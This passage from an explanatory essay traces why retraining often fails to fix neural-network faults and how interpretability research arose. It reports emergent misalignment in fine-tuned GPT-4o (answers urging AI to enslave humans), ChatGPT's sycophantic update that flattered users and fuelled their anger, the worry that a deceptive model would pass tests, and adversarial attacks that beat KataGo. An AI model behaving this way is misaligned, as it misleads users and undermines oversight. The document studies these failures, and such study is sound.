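The violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, including one on 19 December. Waymo claimed "material improvement" since the update. It had also worked with the school district to collect data on buses' light patterns under various conditions, the first step of the repair loop.

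In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, although schools close for part of that time and cameras don't catch every violation. Waymo mentions only software updates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new training examples rather than conventional code.

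Even a count of violations can mislead, as an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Training on more pictures of school buses might have made the question unnecessary, but the immediate error was human, and a count of passed buses would not distinguish it from the earlier failures.

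### Teaching KataGo to avoid a trap

Researchers can test repairs more thoroughly in the board game Go, by playing thousands of games against a repaired network. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human, but Wang and colleagues trained another program, an adversary, that reliably beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

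The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, a mistake that human players easily learn to avoid.

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of the program's practice games from hand-written positions with such rings. The share was 0.08 per cent from December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained network never lost to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a network trained this way, it won 47 per cent of games.

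Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. In the other, they used a different type of network. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

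| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both new attacks added (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
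| Nine rounds against adversaries | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits another weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that. All the other attacks use rings, which differ in size and in the stones they enclose. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a network that had learned to handle one ring often failed on the next.

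The defences had some effect. More search made most attacks less successful, and beating the defended networks took more computation than beating the original one. But attacking still took much less computation than defending. The gift adversary needed 6 per cent of the computation used to train its victim, and the separately trained ring adversary needed less than 5 per cent.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent ring shapes as a general feature, even after many examples in which those shapes decide the game. They infer this from how the networks play, and it fits the results well. More examples might still work. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of attacks might suffice. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times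 as much computation as training against them, so they were short of sufficiently varied examples.

KataGo's original network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer suspected that it had therefore learned a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. The training took 563 days of processor time, and the same trap worked against the new network. The convolutional design is therefore not the explanation, or at least not all of it. The researchers now suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spot.

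### Shortcuts in image recognition

Image classifiers often fail because of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training pictures but has nothing to do with it, as ALVINN did with the grass beside the road. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows in a classifier's training pictures stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. A network that uses only the ground to tell cows from camels is right 95 per cent of the time on those pictures.

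Ten times as many pictures from the same sources would leave that figure unchanged, and new test pictures from those sources wouldn't reveal the problem either. Adding pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass would help, because the ground would be useless as a clue if each animal appeared equally often on both. But someone has to suspect that the network is relying on the ground before collecting such pictures, and the network may then rely on another shortcut, such as the fences that often appear near cows.

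Classifiers can also fail when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to many pixels at once. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied how many examples it takes to prevent this. Their simplest model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a picture x is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a fixed pattern whose signs are reversed in pictures of the other class, and the random noise has standard deviation σ. A simple way to learn the pattern is to multiply each training picture by its label and use the average as the weights, w. To classify a new picture, the program multiplies each number in the picture by the matching weight, adds up the results, and chooses class +1 if the total is positive.

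With 10,000 numbers per picture, a pattern of 1s and −1s, and noise with a standard deviation of 5, a single training example sets each weight to the correct 1 or −1 plus noise of typical size 5. The noise mostly cancels in the weighted sum. For a new picture of class +1, that sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so fewer than one picture in 10,000 is misclassified.

An attacker who can change every number in the picture by up to 0.25 does the most damage by moving each number in the direction that lowers the total. This subtracts 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes. With one training example, the average size of a weight is about 4.07, mostly because of noise, so the attack subtracts about 10,200. That is more than the average total of 10,000, and the classifier does no better than a coin toss. The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary pictures,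 but the attacker can make all of it lower the total.

Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces their average size to about 2.15. The attack then subtracts only about 5,400, and the classifier is again right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Larger pictures need more examples. In this model, σ grows as the fourth root of d, so that ordinary learning stays equally easy as pictures get larger. The noise in the weights after n examples is σ/√n, so keeping it constant requires n to grow as σ², and therefore as √d. With a million numbers per picture, the same protection takes 40 examples, although one is still enough for ordinary accuracy. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which summarises the result, states that the number of examples needed for robust learning in this model grows at least roughly as √d.

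In this model, more data does fix the mistakes, and the extra examples don't need to include attacks. But testing on ordinary pictures wouldn't reveal the shortage of data, because the classifier trained on one example gets nearly all of them right. Real pictures are not a fixed pattern plus independent noise, so we can't use the factor of √d to estimate how many photographs a real classifier would need.

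### When the new data causes the fault

In the three-weight network, correcting one output could spoil another. Something similar happens in language models on a much larger scale. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them.

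In a control experiment, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the users had requested it for a computer security class. The harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. The effect of training on the code depended on what the request implied about the reply. A developer who checked only the code would have found no difference between the two training sets.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions bringing it out much more than others. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning to look for a model that learned the task equally well without the broader change, but found no strong example. They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The shifts for the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those for the unrelated test questions,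 which suggests that both kinds of prompt use some of the same altered parts of the network.

Developers can also cause a broad fault without training on bad examples. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of the model's memory of users, and a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

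OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward gave the model more information about what users liked, but it probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

The model did well on the standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Two days after the release was complete, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step added training examples. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI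 promised to change its training methods and system prompts for later versions, and it also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Going back to the earlier model removed the symptom quickly but did not establish the cause. To find out which of the three named changes mattered, OpenAI would have had to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. It already had the versions with none of the changes and with all three, so it would have needed to train six more. Testing the update's other changes would have required still more versions.

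### Why a passed test doesn't identify the cause

If a fault no longer appears in any test after retraining, the training may have removed its cause, or the network may have learned exceptions for the kinds of cases the engineers collected, and the test results would be the same. To tell which happened, engineers need inputs that don't resemble the added examples but would still trigger the fault if its cause remained. Choosing those inputs requires some idea of what the cause is.

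An engineer can sometimes guess which shortcut a network is taking without looking inside it. If she suspects that a classifier recognises cows by the grass, she can paste the same cow onto different backgrounds and see whether the answer changes. Testing for a shortcut that no person would take is much harder, because few people would think of it. Inspecting the network may suggest what to test, as it did when Pomerleau saw large weights in the upper corners of ALVINN's pictures.

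Engineers can also search for failures without knowing the cause, by training adversaries as Wang and colleagues did. A successful adversary proves that a weakness remains, but one adversary's failure is only weak evidence that the network is safe. The separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games against the network with nine rounds of defence when that network used 4,096 visits of search, and training the adversary further didn't help. Yet the final adversary of the series won 42 per cent of games against the same network, even when the network used sixteen times as much search.

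## Why did researchers begin to study the inside of networks?

Some researchers began to study the inside of networks because engineers who can't see the cause of a fault have to guess what to test next. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus gave nearly this reason in 2013, but by then others had been studying hidden units for more than 25 years, mostly for different reasons.

Researchers have repeatedly described four motives for studying the inside of networks. The first is debugging, or finding faults in order to build better networks. The second is scientific curiosity about how a network solves a problem. The third is accountability, the idea that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it. The fourth is safety, which here means finding out whether a capable system might do harm in untested situations. Many researchers had more than one of these motives, but the main one changed over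 the decades.

### Hidden units in the 1980s

Researchers examined hidden units almost as soon as back-propagation made it practical to train them. Barez and colleagues point to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that single units could represent recognisable properties. His network learned who was related to whom in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Its input identified each person only by an arbitrary label, yet some hidden units came to represent nationality or generation. Hinton wanted to understand how a network could represent concepts, rather than to fix a product.

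In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. They used half of their 208 echoes for training, and the best networks classified about 90 per cent of the rest correctly. A simple program that gave each echo the label of the most similar training example reached 82.7 per cent. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent on 100 echoes each, although they may have used details of the sound that the networks' input lacked.

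Gorman and Sejnowski then worked out which features of the sound the hidden units responded to, and how the weights produced those responses. They also compared the network's strategy with the human listeners'. The network already worked well, so they probably analyzed it more out of curiosity than to debug it.

Others wanted both to understand networks and to improve them. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), complained that anyone who opens up a network, like anyone who opens up a brain, sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed to measure how much each unit matters:

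relevance of a unit = error without the unit − error with the unit

Measuring each unit's relevance directly takes a separate full pass through the training examples. Mozer and Smolensky therefore imagined a dial on each unit that could be turned from 1 (working normally) to 0 (removed). Back-propagation gave them the slope of the error for all the dials at once, and they used each slope to estimate that unit's relevance.

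In one test, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough to solve the task, and removing either the second or the third made almost no difference to the error. But the trained weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so someone who read only the weights would have thought that the second and third inputs mattered too.

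Mozer and Smolensky then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. On one logical task, 17 per cent of ordinary networks with four hidden units failed to learn within 1,000 passes through the examples. No network failed when it was trained on the same examples with eight hidden units and then trimmed to four. The problems were tiny, but the work shows that some researchers already hoped to improve networks by finding out what the units did.

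### Rules that users could read

By the 1990s, companies and scientists were applying neural networks to practical problems, and the lack of explanations had become an obstacle. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Networks competed with expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written if-then rules and could show users the rules behind a conclusion. Baron wrote in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that earlier studies of hidden units had been specific to their subjects, so researchers now looked for a more general form of knowledge, such as an expert system's rules.

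Many early methods of rule extraction treated each hidden unit as a switch and searched for combinations of inputs that turned it on. Suppose a unit receives three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, each with a weight of 2, and switches on when the total exceeds 3. Any two inputs are enough, so the method produces three rules, "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". If a unit has 20 inputs and needs any ten of them, the method produces a correct list of 184,756 rules, which is too long for anyone to read.

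In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided such lists with an algorithm called TREPAN. It allowed rules of the form "at least ten of these 20 conditions hold", which replaces all 184,756 combinations with one line. TREPAN ignored the hidden units. It gave the network examples, recorded its answers, and built a decision tree that matched the network's answers as often as possible.

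An oracle can provide an unlimited number of examples. One task was to diagnose heart disease from data on 303 patients, about 270 of whom were available for training at a time. After four yes-or-no questions, an ordinary tree has divided them into 16 groups of about 17 patients, too few to choose the next question reliably. TREPAN made up more patients who fitted the earlier answers and used the network to diagnose them. It used at least 1,000 real or invented cases to choose each question.

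The algorithm extended the tree where this could most increase its agreement with the network. It estimated the possible gain by multiplying the share of cases that reached a branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagreed. A branch with 30 per cent of cases and 10 per cent disagreement scores 0.03, so the algorithm would extend it before a branch with 5 per cent of cases and 40 per cent disagreement, which scores 0.02. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions to keep it readable. The table shows accuracy on new cases and how often the extracted tree agreed with the network.

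| Task | Network | Tree learned directly from the data | Tree extracted from the network | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than those learned directly from the data, and usually smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the trees learned directly averaged 155 questions, compared with ten for the extracted trees.

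Craven and Shavlik claimed that TREPAN scales well to large networks, but their largest networks had 40 hidden units and 64 inputs. Each input also had a meaning, such as a patient's symptom or a politician's vote, so a reader could understand a question about it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and a reader who knows whether one of them is above 0.4 learns nothing about what the photograph shows. A short decision tree could hardly describe how a network recognises a dog, and a readable one would need questions about ears and fur, which are not among the inputs.

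Researchers extracted rules from networks mainly to gain users' confidence. Craven and Shavlik argued that to trust a system, its designers and users must understand how it reaches its decisions. They also hoped that readable rules would reveal new scientific findings a network had learned from its data. Seeking users' confidence is close to accountability, but the explanations were for the people running the system rather than the people it was used to judge.

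### Changing a network after looking inside

In 2012 a neural network later known as AlexNet won by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers wanted to build on it, but they didn't know why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that without such knowledge "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

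AlexNet is a convolutional network whose first layer contains 96 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the input image and responds wherever the image matches its pattern. Researchers can draw these filters as small images, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's weights, but they can't draw the filters in later layers this way because those don't apply to pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus solved this by running the network backwards. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and passed it back through flipped versions of the same filters to the pixels. The network had kept only the largest activation in each small area during the forward pass, so they recorded where each one came from and returned it there on the way back. The result resembled the parts of the photograph that had produced the activation. For each filter, they showed the results for the nine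 strongest activations side by side.

The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One filter in the fifth layer responded to a group of photographs that seemed to have nothing in common. The backward projection showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

The pictures also revealed two flaws in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, responded to very fine or very coarse patterns but hardly to anything in between. The second layer showed aliasing, which is the false patterns that appear when a program samples a picture too sparsely. AlexNet moved its first filters four pixels at a time. When sampled at every fourth pixel, a stripe pattern that repeats every five pixels looks the same as one that repeats every 20. Sampling every second pixel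 keeps the two patterns distinct.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the steps to two pixels. Both flaws largely disappeared, and the error rate fell. The table shows errors on the 50,000 validation photographs. A "top-5 error" means the correct category was not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
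| With smaller filters and steps | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Also with more filters in the middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| Six of the new networks combined | 36.0% | 14.7% |

All of these networks used the same 1.3 million training photographs, so the improvement did not come from collecting more data. But the drop from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent may not be due to the changes in the first layers alone. AlexNet's designers had split its middle layers between two processors and left out many connections between the halves. Zeiler and Fergus also restored those connections, and they report no test of either change by itself. They arrived at the additional filters in the middle layers by trial and error.

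They also covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and watched how the network's answer changed. When they covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct answer most. Knowing what a filter responds to therefore doesn't show how much the network's answer depends on that feature.

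In 2015 three Google engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, published a post called *Inceptionism*. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels, rather than the weights, to make a chosen output as active as possible. The pictures they produced for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, apparently because the network had seen too few dumbbells without someone lifting them. This was the same kind of diagnosis as ALVINN's grass, but the post became famous for its dreamlike pictures, and its tone was more curious than worried. Zeiler and Fergus mention that Erhan and colleagues had used a similar method in 2009.

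### Explanations for the people affected

Accountability became the most prominent motive in the second half of the 2010s, as companies and authorities began to use machine learning in lending, medicine and criminal justice. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI, seeking methods that would help users understand a system and trust it only as far as was justified. European data protection rules that took effect in 2018 require organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, though lawyers disagree about how much explanation the rules require.

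The most popular explanations of image classifiers were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for a decision. The simplest kind uses the slope of the score for the chosen category with respect to each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = |∂(score) / ∂xᵢ|

This is the same kind of slope that back-propagation computes in training, but with respect to pixels instead of weights. It shows how a tiny change in a pixel would affect the output, which isn't always what people want to know. In the earlier example of two units that detect the road's edge, the output was tanh(6), on the flat part of the curve. Its slope with respect to either unit is less than 0.0001, although the output depends entirely on the two together. Researchers devised many variants to deal with this problem and to make the maps less noisy.

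Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, so that the labels had no real connection to what the photographs showed. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

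Maps based on the plain slope passed the tests, but maps from a popular variant called guided back-propagation hardly changed when much of the network was random. They still outlined the bird or dog because the outline came from the photograph, and an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, would have drawn something similar. People had judged the maps by whether they looked sensible, but these looked sensible whatever the network had learned.

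Guided back-propagation is closely related to Zeiler and Fergus's backward projection. Nie and colleagues argued in 2018 that both methods partly reconstruct the input picture. This casts doubt on what the projections show about the later layers. It casts less doubt on the changes to AlexNet, because Zeiler and Fergus could draw the first-layer filters directly from the weights and judged the new design by its error rate. They had also checked some projections by covering parts of the photographs.

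Passing the sanity checks is a minimum requirement. A map that changes when the weights change depends on the network in some way, but it may still mislead someone who wants to know why a bank's system rejected an application.

### From curiosity to safety

In 2020 Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first article in a series on circuits. They wanted to study networks as early biologists studied cells under the microscope, by examining small parts closely and describing what they saw. They focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and traced the weights between its neurons. One car-detecting neuron, for example, received positive weights from neurons that detected windows above and wheels below. Later work has reinterpreted some of these neurons.

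Unlike a saliency map, a circuit is a claim about how the network computes its answer, and a researcher can check it against the weights. The articles presented this work mainly as natural science, so curiosity was again the main motive. But Olah also had safety in mind. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 with Dario Amodei and others, and both he and Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

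By 2025 safety had become the leading motive, at least at the companies that build the largest models. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. A system that had learned to deceive people would behave well in tests, so its behaviour alone could not show that it was honest. Developers also currently have to discover by trial which tricks make a model reveal dangerous knowledge. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically.

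Amodei also names the other motives in his essay. Lenders in some places must explain their decisions, so they can't use an opaque model to assess mortgages. Biologists can't learn much from a model that predicts proteins using patterns they don't understand. Amodei also hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and he urged competitors to invest in interpretability. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027.

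Pomerleau rejected the description of networks as black boxes in 1992, and rule extraction already had its own survey by 1995. Amodei writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that networks were inscrutable black boxes, which may describe what most engineers thought. The scale of the research and the reason for it have since changed. Amodei is a chief executive, and his essay is good evidence of why his company invests in this research, but not that the research will make its models safe. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can handle the dangerous failures that ordinary tests miss.

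The common story is therefore partly right. Nearly all these researchers were dissatisfied with the opacity of networks, from the "pile of goo" description in 1988 to Amodei's essay. Dissatisfaction with trial and error mattered most around 2013, in image recognition. Before that it was one motive among several, and afterwards it was rarely the main one.

### Building readable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that much of this effort is misdirected when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that people should build readable models from the start. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would itself be a readable model that gave the same answers, so nobody would need the opaque one. Any other explanation must be wrong in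 some cases.

TREPAN's results illustrate her point. Its tree for promoters disagreed with the network on 14.3 per cent of new cases, so someone who used the tree to explain the network's decisions would get the network's decision wrong in those cases. The tree for heart disease was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network, so a hospital might reasonably use the tree instead.

Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could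 check every step and point out a mistake in the record.

She was equally critical of saliency maps. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight much the same parts of a photograph of a husky.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions based on a table of facts about a person. Nobody has a readable model that can translate or write programs nearly as well as a large language model, so people can't simply choose one for these tasks. She also encouraged designing more readable neural networks, for instance for images. For language, the question is how much performance a developer would have to give up to make a network more readable.

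In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix several concepts, and researchers have fewer connections to trace when they study it.

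The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing the activation of every other part with its average. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

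One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers thought they might have understood them even without knowing the task.

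Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket and averages this signal over all the preceding text. Suppose the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two. With the same two brackets in 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model writes only one. Because Gao and colleagues understood this mechanism, they could predict that long lists would cause the mistake without waiting for a failure in use. Tests confirmed the prediction, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

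The three circuits that the researchers explained by hand are the best cases, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day to explain. The circuit for tracking a variable's type was harder to describe fully. For many of the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. If the removable loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, as in Liu and Gore's formula, training a dense model with that much more computation would cut this loss by 54 to 68 per cent. Gao and colleagues could not keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

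They therefore see sparse models mainly as a tool for studying dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to use the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

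In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls training readable models a downside that the researchers accept because it makes the circuits so clean. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives safety motives for the work, including better oversight and early warning of dangerous behaviour. The experiment shares Rudin's method, but its purpose is to explain the opaque models that she would rather replace in high-stakes decisions.

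*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits differ from the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had already warned that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test.

Another study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examined what individual weights do across all the training text instead of on a chosen task. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the description on text the model had not used to write it. By this test, 17 to 35 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones. Sparsity made the weights considerably easier to interpret, but most of the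 non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no adequate explanation.

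## What can today's tools read inside a large model?

The large models in everyday use were not trained to be readable, so researchers have to work with whatever activations these models produce. They usually look for directions in activation space that correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Finding such directions is now fairly routine, but showing that the model uses them is much harder. Most disputes about today's tools are about whether the model uses the directions they find.

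### Probes

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether one layer of a language model holds information about tense. They run the model on several thousand sentences that people have labelled as past or not past, record the layer's activations for each sentence, and fit weights w and a constant b in this formula:

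probability of past tense = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w·a is the sum of each activation times its weight, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The language model doesn't change. If the probe does well on new sentences, a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover the tense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers. According to Barez and colleagues, such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations.

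Some probes succeeded more because of what they learned in training than because of what the network had encoded. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. They tested two probes on one layer of the language model ELMo, and both got 97 per cent of parts of speech right. A linear probe also got 71 per cent of the arbitrary labels right, while a probe with a hidden layer got 93 per cent. Because the second probe could memorise so much, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo had encoded them.

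Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In the earlier example with two neurons, "noun" was the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "plural" was (−0.71, 0.71). A probe with the weights (−0.71, 0.71) returns 0 for a singular noun and 1 for a plural one, so it never makes a mistake. But if the next layer reads only the "noun" direction, it gets 1 in both cases, and the rest of the network behaves the same whether the noun is singular or plural. To discover this, a researcher has to remove the plural direction from the activations and check whether the output changes.

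### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. Training adjusts E, D and the constants c and d to lower this loss:

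loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The rest is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of all the features multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose.

In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, feature 2 alone, at strength 1, gives the activations (0.31, 0.95). The autoencoder can rebuild this point exactly, either with feature 2 at strength 1 or with features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the single feature and 0.32 for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

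The penalty also causes errors. Reporting feature 2 at 0.95 instead of 1 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the loss is lowest when the reconstruction is slightly wrong. A feature that is present at only 0.04 isn't reported at all, because reporting it would raise the penalty by more than it would reduce the error. Like the toy network, the autoencoder would also report feature 2 when only features 1 and 3 are present, even though it would rebuild the activations almost perfectly.

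Researchers applied the method to small language models in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and many of them had a clear theme. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, to flattery or to deception.

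When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model generated claims that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature's direction affects the output, which a probe alone can't show. It is less clear what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

### Four objections to the dictionaries

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained. Leaving out the unexplained part makes a model perform worse. Also in 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. It performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth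 of the computation. If the removable loss falls with the sixth root of computation, the substitution raised this loss by about 47 per cent.

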